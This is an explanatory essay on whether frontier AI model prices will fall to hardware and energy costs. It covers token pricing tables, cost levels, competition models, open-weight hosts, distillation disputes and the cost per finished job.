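# Will the price of running frontier AI models fall to the cost of hardware and energy, and which providers would keep an advantage?

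## What AI providers sell, what it costs them, and what makes a product a commodity

A large language model is a computer program that can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks in response to written instructions. To train one, a company runs thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, using very large amounts of text to set the model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its responses. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference, and it is a separate cost that continues for as long as the model has users. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their competitors mostly sell inference. A customer sends text, the model produces more text, and the seller charges for both.

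The price of that service has fallen steeply since 2023, and people who follow the industry disagree about how much further it will fall. Some think models are becoming so alike that competition will push the price down to the cost of chips and electricity, making selling AI a business like selling grid power. Others expect large profits to last for the makers of the best models, the few companies able to pay for training, or firms elsewhere in the industry. Much of this disagreement is real, but some of it comes from people using "price" and "cost" to mean different things.

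### Tokens and the price list

Providers charge for inference by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word, and list prices in dollars per million tokens. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a research survey, treats the token as the unit in which the industry produces, measures and bills its output, and compares its role to that of the kilowatt-hour in the industrial age. The rates below come from *Pricing*, Anthropic's current price list for its Claude models.

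| Model | New input | Output | Cached input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $40.00 | $0.20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 |

New input is text the model has not yet processed, cached input is text it has already processed and the provider has stored, and output is the text it generates. The provider calculates a bill by multiplying the tokens in each category by that category's rate and adding up the results, as OpenAI explains to its business customers.

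Output costs five times as much as new input in every row of that table. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) attribute the difference to the computing work each requires in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a study of how businesses buy AI. The chips can process a whole prompt in a single pass, but they have to generate an answer one token at a time. Cached input is cheapest because the provider reuses the results of an earlier pass and skips most of the computation.

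The cached rate matters a great deal for agents, but hardly at all for someone who asks a chatbot one question. An agent is a program in which a model works through a long task in many steps and receives the accumulated material again at each step. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, each including the same 100,000 tokens of instructions and documents. At the rate for new input, that material would cost $40 with Fable 5.2. With caching, the customer pays $1.00 to store it (Anthropic charges $10 per million tokens for storage that lasts five minutes) and $0.98 for the 49 later readings, a total of $1.98, if the steps follow each other quickly enough. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's strongest public model, at the same headline prices of $8 and $40, but with a cached rate of $0.40. The same material would cost $2.96 with Astra, about 50% more.

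Even a single model therefore has a range of prices. Anthropic halves its rates for customers who submit work in bulk and can wait for the results, and doubles them for customers who want Fable 5.2 to respond up to two and a half times as fast. Large customers may also negotiate undisclosed discounts.

The price of a finished job also depends on how many tokens it uses. Many models generate reasoning tokens, the intermediate working before an answer, and customers pay for those too. He and colleagues point out that a small model that reasons at length can sometimes reach the same answer as a large model that reasons very little. A customer who switches to a model with cheaper tokens may therefore need more of them, and save less than the price list suggests.

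### The chain of businesses

Several kinds of company share what the customer pays. Chip makers, of which Nvidia is the largest, design and sell the processors. Cloud providers, the three biggest of which are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, buy those processors, install them in data centres and rent them out. Labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train their own models. Inference hosts, such as Together AI, Fireworks and DeepInfra, sell access to models they did not train, usually open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Applications, such as coding assistants, customer-service systems and legal research tools, send their users' requests to a model. There are also a few marketplaces. The main one, OpenRouter, gives developers one connection to hundreds of models and takes a fee of about 5 per cent.

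Many firms occupy more than one of these positions. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains the Gemini models and builds applications on them. Anthropic sells its models directly and, according to its product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. More than 40 per cent of its revenue comes through those three companies' marketplaces (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026, *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*), and the three also sell Anthropic computing power. Anthropic has not disclosed how much it pays each of them or earns through each, so outsiders cannot tell how the lab and the cloud split the customer's dollar.

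When a lab rents chips, the price it pays includes profit for both the cloud provider and Nvidia. AI could therefore sell at exactly the cost of hardware and energy while those suppliers still made large profits.

### Three levels of cost

Marginal cost is the extra expense of producing one more unit, and average cost is the total expense divided by the number of units. The two differ widely in this industry because training costs the same however many questions the model answers. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, the technology analyst Evans treats inference as a marginal cost and training as a fixed cost that a lab can recover if its revenue grows large enough.

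People who predict that prices will fall to "the cost of energy and compute" may have any of three figures in mind:

- **Electricity cost** is the power and cooling needed to produce a token, and nothing else.
- **Serving cost** is electricity cost plus the hardware, data centre and operations that produce the token.
- **Full cost** is serving cost plus a share of the research and training that produced the model.

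The marginal cost of a token depends on how busy the machines are. A host with idle chips pays only for a little electricity to produce one more token, so it gains from selling at almost any price above that. Once its chips are fully used, it needs more machines to produce more tokens, and the marginal cost rises to the serving cost. Excess computing capacity can therefore push prices below serving cost for a while, but companies selling at those prices don't earn enough to replace their machines as they wear out.

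Serving cost is partly an estimate. An idle chip costs nearly as much to own as one in use, so the cost of each token depends on utilisation, the share of paid-for capacity that does billable work. It also depends on how long the hardware lasts, and Evans notes that nobody yet knows whether to assume five years or seven. A $35,000 processor costs $7,000 a year if it lasts five years and $5,000 a year if it lasts seven.

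The levels can be far apart. In an invented example, a lab spends $1 billion on research and training for a new model and sells 250 trillion tokens before a better model replaces it. Serving a million tokens costs $2, including $0.20 for electricity. Research and training add $4 per million tokens, so the full cost is $6. The table gives the lab's results at four prices. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers.

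| Price per million tokens | Revenue | Cost of serving | Gross margin | Result after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 (electricity cost) | $50 million | $500 million | below zero | loss of $1.45 billion |
| $2 (serving cost) | $500 million | $500 million | 0% | loss of $1 billion |
| $4 | $1 billion | $500 million | 50% | loss of $500 million |
| $6 (full cost) | $1.5 billion | $500 million | 67% | break-even |

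At $2, the lab covers the cost of the chips and electricity it uses but recovers none of the $1 billion it spent on training. Unless investors step in, it goes bankrupt. An inference host that downloaded a similar open-weight model could stay in business at the same price because it has no training cost to recover.

At $4 the lab has a gross margin of 50 per cent but still loses half a billion dollars. The gross margins of 40 to 50 per cent on inference that Evans cites from press reports therefore do not establish that any provider is profitable, because they include server depreciation but not the cost of training the next model. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic took in $16.3 billion and spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, yet made an operating loss of $693 million, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*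 (2026).

The full cost per token also falls as sales rise. If the invented lab sold 500 trillion tokens instead of 250 trillion, the training share would drop to $2 per million tokens and the full cost to $4. The lab would then break even at the price that lost it half a billion dollars before. A company that sells more tokens therefore has an advantage even if its chips and electricity are no cheaper than anyone else's.

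### Commodities, and what a falling price shows

A commodity is a product that buyers regard as the same whoever sells it, so they choose on price. Electricity comes close, since a kilowatt-hour is equally useful whichever power station it comes from. Tokens as a whole are further from being a commodity. He and colleagues compare them with kilowatt-hours but concede that tokens differ widely in how useful they are.

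Whether a model is a commodity depends on how buyers behave, which varies across the market. When a lab publishes a model's parameters, any number of hosts can sell that same model. Demirer and colleagues counted 90 inference hosts in late 2025, up from 27 at the start of that year, and found more than 20 of them offering some of the same models. These hosts still compete on speed and reliability, but because the model is identical, competition also pushes prices down. Prices tend to stay higher and steadier when the lab keeps the parameters to itself and controls who may sell access.

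A commodity can sell for more than it costs to produce. Oil is a commodity, and oil producers make large profits in a shortage. In ordinary times, a commodity's price settles near the costs of the most expensive producer that buyers still need, and producers with lower costs keep the difference. If AI becomes a commodity, a provider with cheap power or machines that it keeps busy could therefore still profit at a price that barely covers its competitors' costs.

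Falling AI prices don't necessarily mean that competition is pushing prices towards cost, because costs may be falling too. The lab in the earlier example charges $6 and spends $2 on serving, a gross margin of 67 per cent. If better chips and software cut its serving cost to $1 the following year and it charges $3, its price has halved but its margin is unchanged. If competitors instead force its price down to $1.20, its margin shrinks to 17 per cent.

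Recent price cuts leave the same uncertainty about margins. Anthropic lowered the price of its top model from $10 and $50 per million tokens to $8 and $40 when Fable 5.2 replaced Fable 5.1. OpenAI made the same reduction with GPT-6.2 Astra, which it launched on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). If either company's serving cost per token fell by more than a fifth between the two models, its percentage margin rose. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of performance that was state-of-the-art in 2023 had fallen about a thousandfold by late 2025. That drop is compatible with high margins or none, depending on how fast costs fell.

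### Two questions and four answers

Evans places the price of a token somewhere between the seller's marginal cost and the buyer's return from using it. That gap is wide when a few dollars' worth of tokens can replace hours of a programmer's time. The dispute is about where in that gap prices will settle and who will still make a profit once they do. The second question needs a separate answer because companies at any point in the supply chain could capture the profit.

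Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, describe two opposed expectations, a market that a few winners dominate and a market in which capable open-weight models turn inference into a commodity. The arguments in circulation divide more finely than that:

- Models are becoming interchangeable, so competition will bring the price down to serving cost and leave labs with little to pay for training.
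- Buyers will go on paying a frontier premium, an extra price for the best model available, because a slightly better answer is worth far more to them than the tokens cost.
- Training and data centres will become so expensive that only a few sellers survive, and those few will be able to charge enough to cover their full cost and more.
- Most of the profit will go to other businesses in the chain, such as the applications built on top of the models or the clouds and chip makers underneath them.

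Someone can hold more than one of these views at once. An application company would want inference to sell at serving cost, and a chip maker can prosper under any of the four. The newest models could also keep a premium while models a year older sell at serving cost. The answer for the industry as a whole would then depend on how much of the world's work needs the newest model.

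## The case that prices will fall to the cost of hardware and energy

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a strong version of this prediction to the US Senate's commerce committee on 8 May 2025. When Senator Ted Budd asked how federal policy could help the American AI industry, Altman answered that energy would matter most in the end. He expected robots to make chips and networking equipment one day, at lower and lower cost, "but an electron is an electron". Eventually, he said, "the cost of AI will converge to the cost of energy" (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025).

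He repeated the idea a month later in his essay *The Gentle Singularity*, this time specifying that the cost would converge "as datacenter production gets automated". People would build the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way. Those robots would then mine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to produce more robots, chip plants and data centres. Altman said an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours of electricity. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar pays for about 29,000 queries, so everyday chatbot use would be almost free if electricity were the only cost.

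This forecast of what AI will cost to produce in the long run depends on robots making hardware cheap. In the invented example above, serving a million tokens cost $2, including $0.20 for electricity. Automation would have to remove most of the other $1.80. Cheaper factory work might not be enough, because the price of a chip also includes the profits of the companies that design and manufacture it. Those profits would shrink only if several companies owned automated plants and competed.

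Costs have been falling quickly even without robots. In his written statement to the same hearing, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), Altman estimated that the cost of using a given level of AI capability drops about tenfold every year. In March 2026 he said that the cost of getting the same answer to a hard problem had fallen about a thousandfold between o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and GPT-5.4, released roughly 16 months later. He credited better methods for developing, training and running models.

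Even if this case is right, sellers could still make money. In March, Altman said he hoped to make AI "too cheap to meter", a phrase he borrowed from the energy industry, where he admitted it "didn't quite work" (Rev, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*). In the same talk he described a future in which "intelligence is a utility like electricity or water" and people buy it from OpenAI on a meter. He expects the basic science to become widely known and simple enough to fit on a T-shirt, but he also expects sellers to differ in how much infrastructure they own and how well their models fit into customers' work. He compared this to TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, which can make chips that nobody else can, although everyone understands how a transistor works.

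### How competition would push the price down to cost

If only one company could make a good model, it could charge $6 per million tokens even after its costs had fallen to $0.20. The price forecast therefore also needs an argument about competition. Economists usually make that argument with the Bertrand model of competition, in which sellers of an identical product compete only on price.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), an experiment in which language models set prices, uses a market small enough to work through by hand. With the paper's figures converted to cents, two firms can each produce a unit for 10 cents. Buyers want 1,000 units, will pay up to 36 cents per unit, and all buy from the cheaper firm. If the prices are equal, the firms split the sales. Prices move in steps of 1.3 cents.

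Suppose both firms charge 36 cents. Each sells 500 units and earns $130. A firm that cuts its price to 34.7 cents sells all 1,000 units and earns $247, and its rival then has the same incentive to go lower. The cutting stops at 12.6 cents, where each firm earns $13 and would earn no more by cutting again. With a third firm, it continues to 11.3 cents. If firms could change their prices by tiny amounts, two would be enough to bring the price down to the cost of 10 cents.

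In AI, the 10 cents corresponds to the marginal cost of a token, which equals the serving cost unless machines are idle. Price competition alone would therefore normally bring prices down to the combined cost of hardware and energy. Prices would fall to the cost of energy alone only if hardware became nearly free, as Altman expects, or if there were a glut of idle chips.

For prices to fall to cost, buyers also have to see the models as equivalent. Suppose a rival sells a weaker model at its cost of $2 per million tokens, and a law firm gets $3 more value from the same number of tokens on a better model. The better model's owner can then charge the firm almost $5. Competition still limits that price, and He and colleagues argue that new rival releases lower the limit even if no customer switches.

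Prices will fall to cost only if switching providers is cheap as well. A company that uses 5 billion tokens a year might have to spend $10,000 rewriting and retesting its software before it could switch. Its current provider could charge $2 more per million tokens than a rival, and switching would still take a year to pay for itself. Sellers in such a market compete for new customers and make their profit on existing ones.

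A seller that cuts its price needs enough capacity to serve the buyers it attracts. If its data centres are already full, the cut gains it nothing, and if every provider's are full, the price rises until enough buyers drop out. In March 2026 Altman said that if OpenAI lacked capacity, either it couldn't sell or "the price gets really high and it kind of goes to rich people". He also said the company had always been short of computing power, so it did not have the necessary capacity when he spoke. Such a shortage can keep prices above cost until construction catches up with demand.

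Competition pushes the price down to cost only if at least two sellers have similar costs. If the cheapest provider can serve a million tokens for $1 and the next cheapest needs $1.50, the price settles just under $1.50 and the cheapest provider keeps nearly 50 cents. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) proves a similar result for a proposed platform that routes each user's queries to competing providers. Almost all queries end up with the cheapest provider that meets the required quality, and its average profit per query approaches the gap between its own cost and the second-lowest. Training costs don't affect this gap, because a company has already spent that money by the time it sets its prices.

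Prices will also fall to cost only if sellers don't coordinate. In the two-firm example, each firm earns $130 a month as long as both charge 36 cents. A firm that undercuts earns $247 once, then perhaps $13 a month after its rival responds. Firms that can see each other's published prices may work this out and hold their prices without discussing it. That is much easier for three or four labs than for the 90 inference hosts that Demirer and colleagues counted. Anthropic and OpenAI charge identical headline prices for their best models, but either fierce competition or quiet coordination could explain the match.

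### Open models and common interfaces

People who expect prices to fall to cost think these conditions are becoming true, and some have thought so since 2023. In early April of that year, Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated an internal document arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", or lasting advantage over competitors. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text for the research firm SemiAnalysis in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, but said they disagreed with it. Fortune (2023) identified Sernau as its author.

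LLaMA, a model made by Meta, leaked a few weeks before Sernau wrote his memo. Outsiders were soon running it on laptops and adapting it to new uses for about $100. Sernau wrote that they were doing things with $100 and a model of 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion parameters. Researchers at Berkeley had compared their own small model, Koala, with ChatGPT, and more than half the time people either preferred Koala or had no preference. Sernau concluded that people would not pay for a restricted model if free ones were about as good.

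Customers did pay for closed models, and Anthropic earns billions of dollars from them. Sernau also expected cheap, rapid changes to small models to beat expensive training from scratch, but many of today's strongest open-weight models come from large companies such as Alibaba. His point about entry has held up better. Splitting Infinity's *Economic futures for LLM inference* points out that a company hosting open-weight models needs chips and good engineers but no research programme of its own.

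Michael Ryaboy of Inference.net, a company that sells this kind of service, calls the result a race to the bottom. In *Arbitraging Down LLM Inference to the Cost of Electricity* (2025), he claims that hosts without their own model almost never have margins above 20 per cent, though he cites no accounts for this. He expects prices to fall towards the cost of electricity once owners of gaming computers and former cryptocurrency-mining machines start selling inference on hardware they have already paid for.

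Unlike Altman's route to the electricity cost, this one lasts only as long as the supply of idle machines. It also suits small models better than large ones. A version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 runs on a single consumer graphics card (Dubach, 2026, *AI Models Are the New Rebar*), but Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, with a trillion parameters, needs far more memory than any such card has.

Switching has become easier because most providers now accept requests in the format that OpenAI designed. Dubach writes that a developer can often change models by editing two lines of code. Free software called LiteLLM puts more than 100 providers behind one interface. He concludes that for most uses "the customer buys on price". Ryaboy makes the same claim only about open-weight models, where it is easier to defend. Dubach concedes that a model customized on one provider's system can't move to another. He and colleagues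 add that labs have their own formats for letting models operate other software, so a developer who changes labs must still rewrite some code. Ease of switching also doesn't establish how often businesses switch.

### Distillation

Followers can also catch up with a leader by using the leader's own model. In distillation, developers ask a strong "teacher" model questions and train a weaker "student" model on its best answers. Vicuna, one of Sernau's examples, cost $300 to train on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online.

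*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, describes a more organised case. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query. Querying costs little compared with training. At Fable 5.2's list price, a billion tokens of output cost $40,000, less than 1 per cent of the $5.6 million that DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, gave as the training cost of its V3 model.

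That $5.6 million figure is disputed. In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), their advisory, calls DeepSeek's figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data the company obtained through distillation. The agencies say distillation is the core of the six companies' strategy and that it greatly shortened their development times and cut their training spending. China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and said distillation is a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, as Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

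Reuters reported the same disagreement about distillation in November. A US official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and both sides have reasons to slant their answers, because the United States is tightening restrictions on chip sales to China and Chinese companies want credit for their own work.

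How long price competition lasts depends partly on whether the followers caught up mainly through distillation or through their own engineering. Reuters notes that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities and doesn't remove the need for advanced computing power. If distillation explains most of the catching up, the followers depend on the leaders. American labs could slow them by detecting and blocking it, and the followers would have little to learn from if the leaders stopped improving. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation would leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. If the followers' own engineering explains most of it, price pressure will continue whatever the American labs do. Altman expects the science to become common knowledge, which would also keep pressure on prices.

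### Who would pay for training?

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, sees a "winner's curse" for companies that make models. They do the hard work and are then "one copy away from that being commoditized", he said in a November 2025 interview quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *Nadella's truth*. Microsoft would benefit from commoditized models because it sells cloud services and applications that use them. But if Nadella is right, it is hard to see why anyone would fund the next model, since the hypothetical lab that sold at serving cost recovered none of the $1 billion it spent on training. Without new models, companies that rely on distillation would have no stronger model to learn from.

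Splitting Infinity argues that progress would slow and prices would fall anyway. In its scenario, labs get disappointing returns from ever larger training runs, cut their research and concentrate on selling inference. Everyone else then catches up, competition brings prices down to marginal cost, and inference becomes about 100 times cheaper. A trained model doesn't wear out, so hosts could keep selling the last generation for years. The logic holds, but the slowdown hasn't happened so far. Models kept improving quickly through 2026, and the labs kept paying to train new ones.

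Companies and governments might also keep funding training for reasons other than selling tokens. Dubach argues that Meta gave its Llama models away to stop any other company from controlling the technology underneath its social networks. Altman told Budd that OpenAI would release its own open model so that people would build on American technology. Reuters reports that Chinese government documents encourage distillation to make AI cheaper for the country's manufacturers. Such sponsors can accept prices that never repay the cost of training, but they can also stop when their priorities change or when the next model costs more than the strategy is worth.

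Investors may be slower to leave a poor business than the objection implies. Dubach quotes David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia, who wrote that without a monopoly or oligopoly, businesses with high fixed costs and low marginal costs "almost always see prices competed down to marginal cost, like airlines". Cahn was writing about renting out chips, and Dubach extends the point to models. Airlines worldwide made a net profit of only 0.8 per cent of revenue between 1945 and 2000, yet kept buying aircraft. But an aircraft can fly for decades, while cheaper equivalents of a model may appear within a year or two, so a lab's investors have much less time to recover their money.

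A lab might recover its training costs by charging well above serving cost while its model is the best on sale, then let the price fall once competitors catch up. Buyers of the best model would pay for research, and everyone else would get last year's models for little more than the cost of chips and power. Whether this can support a lab depends on how much more buyers will pay for the best model, and for how many months.

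## The case that the best models will keep a higher price

Competition pushes prices down to cost only if buyers see the competing models as equivalent. People who expect the best models to keep a higher price think buyers have good reasons to see the models as different.

Economists say that two products differ vertically when everyone agrees which is better and would choose it at equal prices, and horizontally when some buyers would choose one and some the other. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, argues that language models differ in both ways, and either kind of difference lets a seller charge more than cost.

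The law firm in the earlier example would pay almost $5 per million tokens for the better of two models when the weaker one sold for $2. If every buyer ranks the models the same way, only the better model's seller can charge this premium. But if an architecture practice gets $3 more value from the other model, each seller can charge its own customers almost $5 even if its rival charges $2, and neither needs to have the best model overall.

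Fradkin thinks horizontal differences, where models suit different customers, matter especially to the labs. Someone releases a more capable model several times a year, so no lab can count on always having the best one. A lab whose model suits particular customers can keep its markup when a rival is ahead.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 507 simulated business requests, such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims, with 20 attempts at each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had similar overall success rates, at 66.5 and 65.4 per cent. GPT-5.4 did better on travel bookings, by 68 per cent to 50, while Opus 5 did better on a consulting firm's IT and personnel requests, by 66 per cent to 55. A travel agency and a consultancy could therefore sensibly choose different models at the same price, at least until the next release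 changes the scores.

Test scores don't measure some of the differences between models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points to the formats a model accepts, the tools and guarantees sold with it, and how cautious it is or how much initiative it takes. The blogger whoisnnamdi, in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, adds uptime, customer support, privacy terms and brand. These differences may help explain why many buyers in 2025 paid about ten times as much for closed models as for open ones with similar scores.

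### The cost of a finished job

The argument for a higher price for better models is that customers want finished work, and tokens may be a small part of what that work costs them. Suppose an attempt costs *a* in tokens, checking it costs *r* in someone's time, and it succeeds with probability *p*. If attempts are independent, the customer needs 1/*p* of them on average, so a finished job costs (*a* + *r*)/*p*. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the cost of checking and uses *a*/*p*.

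Suppose model A costs $2 an attempt and succeeds 90 per cent of the time, while model B costs $0.50 and succeeds 30 per cent of the time.

| Cost of checking one attempt | Finished job with A | Finished job with B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2.00 / 0.9 = $2.22 | $0.50 / 0.3 = $1.67 |
| $10 | $12.00 / 0.9 = $13.33 | $10.50 / 0.3 = $35.00 |

B is cheaper when checking costs almost nothing, as when automated tests can check code. A becomes cheaper once a check costs more than 25 cents, which pays for 18 seconds of a worker's time at $50 an hour. If each check costs $10, A's owner could raise its price from $2 to almost $21.50 an attempt, and A would still be cheaper than B.

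*HYPE-EDIT-1* (Chan and Allen, 2026) measured this effect in image editing. Chan and Allen ran seven models ten times on each of 100 marketing and design edits, had five people judge every result, and added 28 cents per image for review time. ByteDance's Seedream 4.0 cost $0.03 an image but $1.42 per acceptable edit, while Riverflow 2 cost $0.15 an image and $0.66 per acceptable edit. Chan and Allen work for Sourceful, which makes Riverflow, so its first place should be treated with some caution. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also beat the cheapest models, at $0.95 per acceptable edit.

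The formula assumes that the person checking catches every mistake. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) adds a "price of error" for mistakes that have consequences and calculates it for medical diagnosis from malpractice data. If about one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit and a lawsuit costs $500,000, each error costs $333 on average. A model that makes one fewer error per 100 diagnoses is then worth $3.33 more per diagnosis, while 2,000 tokens of Fable 5.2's output cost 8 cents. The estimate leaves out harm to the patient, so the real figure should be higher.

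Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the investment research firm PitchBook, applied similar arithmetic to business agents in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (July 2026), adding $17 of staff time for each failed attempt. Each completed job then cost $2.56 with Claude Opus 4.8, at $0.60 an attempt, and $5.83 with Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, at $0.13 an attempt. But Rolfes assumed the success rates, 90 per cent for Opus and 75 per cent for Muse Spark, instead of measuring them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $2.62 per completed job with an assumed success rate of 88 per cent. At 90 per cent it would have cost $2.18, less than Opus.

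The formula's weakest assumption is that attempts are independent. A model that misunderstands a task is likely to misunderstand it again. In Li and colleagues' test, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 52 per cent of attempts, so 20 independent attempts would have solved practically every task. In fact, 20 attempts solved only 89 per cent of tasks, and the model failed every attempt at the rest. Rolfes concludes that the formula overstates how well cheap models perform, because retrying often doesn't help.

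Correlated failures can also favour a cheap model, though. Suppose B always succeeds on the same 30 per cent of jobs and fails on the rest, while A succeeds 90 per cent of the time on any job. If checking is free, a customer can try B once and pass its failures to A, for an average of $2.06 a job instead of $2.22 with A alone. If each check costs $10, that method costs $19.83 a job, compared with $13.33 for A alone. But a customer that can tell in advance which jobs B will get right can send only those to B and the rest to A, for an average of $12.48 a job.

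The cost of human checking also matters less when tokens are expensive. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), where models worked on long computer tasks for 94 minutes on average, GPT-6 Astra cost $838 per solved task at list prices and Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 cost $19. A $10 check is small compared with that difference. More than 80 per cent of every model's spending went on tasks it never solved. Astra is the stronger model, so it probably solved some tasks that hy4 could not, and customers with those tasks could not have used the cheaper model.

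### Selling to customers with different needs

A lab can't see how much each customer values accuracy, so it can't charge everyone the most they would pay. *The Economics of Large Language Models*, by Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, works out what it should do instead. In the theory, each buyer has many tasks and puts its own value on doing each one accurately. Extra tokens improve accuracy, but by less and less. A buyer's whole list of tasks reduces to one number, θ (theta), which measures how much the buyer gains from AI. For a buyer with *n* tasks worth *w* each, θ is proportional to *w* × *n*^(1−σ), where σ, between 0 and 1, is higher when extra tokens keep their value for longer. If σ is 0.5, having four times as many tasks raises θ as much as having tasks worth twice as much.

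Under certain conditions, a lab with no competitors profits most by charging each buyer a fee for a token budget and then selling tokens within that budget at marginal cost. The lab can therefore make a large profit even when an extra token sells for only what it costs to produce. Labs mostly charge developers a flat rate per token with no fee. In the Toulouse School of Economics interview *How should AI be priced?* (2026), Alex Smolin reads this as a sign that they are putting growth ahead of short-term profit.

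Then a cheap open model enters, and competing hosts sell it at marginal cost. In the theory, the leader's remaining advantage is that its model gains more from fine-tuning, which means further training on a customer's own material. The market can split into three groups:

- Buyers with a low θ use only the open model.
- Buyers in the middle stay with the leader, which has to sell them enough computing that they have no reason to add any from the open model.
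- Buyers with a high θ buy as much from the leader as they would if the open model didn't exist.

The leader keeps its biggest customers because its advantage grows with their needs. Under one set of parameter values in the theory, a mid-sized buyer who would want 4 units of the open model's computing can do the same work with 2.5 units of the leader's. A buyer with twice the θ would want 16 units of the open model's computing but needs only 6.3 of the leader's.

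Smolin advises the leader to cut prices for the middle group. That also limits what it can charge its best customers, because they could choose the mid-range package instead. Depending on costs and on how buyers are distributed, any of the three groups may be empty, including the one that pays most. The theory assumes a single leader whose advantage never disappears, and it leaves out the cost of training. It explains how a premium can survive a cheap rival, but not whether the premium would pay for the next model.

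### When a cheaper model is good enough

Suppose a third model, C, costs $0.50 an attempt and succeeds 85 per cent of the time. With a $10 check on each attempt, a finished job costs $12.35 with C, and A's owner has to cut its price from $2 to about $1.12 to match that. When B was the only rival, the owner could charge almost $21.50. A is as good as before, but its premium depends on how far ahead it is of the next-best model.

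*Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* reports a similar pattern in experiments with Llama and Qwen models. The competitive price was either close to the winning provider's cost or well above it, depending on the task and the quality the user required.

On some tests, cheaper models already score almost as well as more expensive ones. *Claw-Eval* (2026) measures the share of general tasks that a model solves in all three of three attempts. GLM 5 Turbo, from the Chinese lab Z.AI, solved 57 per cent at $0.58 per task solved, and GPT-5.4 solved 60 per cent at $2.69. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 71 per cent at $2.67. If a person had to check every attempt, Opus would become cheaper overall than GLM once each check cost more than about $2.06, or two and a half minutes of work at $50 an hour. Whether the higher price is worth paying can therefore depend on how long the results take to check.

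Premiums should also shrink as models make fewer mistakes that a better model could correct. In *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), a test of 24 models on 690 office tasks, the strongest model failed only one task in 40, so a better one could add very little. Among the cheaper models, those that gave the best value were all open-weight models from Chinese labs. Customers can sometimes close the remaining gap by training a model further. When Li and colleagues did this with Qwen3.8-27B, using their simulated business workflows, its success rate rose from 52 to 61 per cent, about level with GPT-6 Astra's 58 per cent.

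A premium can also disappear quickly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) calculates that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, once cost 83 times as much per token as other models. Within two quarters, they cost about half as much as other models. The paper attributes this change mainly to DeepSeek's open-weight R1. Buyers had been paying extra for a feature that one lab offered and others soon copied. Labs have since found newer abilities to charge extra for.

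### Staying ahead

The software blogger Nicolas (2026), in *The moat is moot*, accepts that rivals soon match every model, but argues that the labs can stay ahead by releasing new ones. Nicolas cites the research group Epoch AI's estimates of the capability lag, the time open-weight models take to match an earlier frontier model. The lag averaged three months from 2023 to late 2025 and four months in 2026, so it has not been shrinking. Anthropic and OpenAI typically release a new model every eight weeks, so by the time rivals catch up with one, its maker is selling a better one. Average prices on OpenRouter fit this account, since closed models cost 4.3 times as much as open ones in January 2026 and 6.2 times as much in October.

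Gradient Flow's *Open Models Will Absorb Most of the AI Spend* starts from similar facts and reaches the opposite conclusion. It puts the lead at two to six months and describes frontier pricing as a treadmill. The shorter the lead, the more a lab must charge to recover its costs before rivals catch up. If the invented lab with $1 billion of research and training costs sells 60 trillion tokens a month, it must charge $2.78 per million tokens above serving cost with a six-month lead, $4.17 with four months and $8.33 with two.

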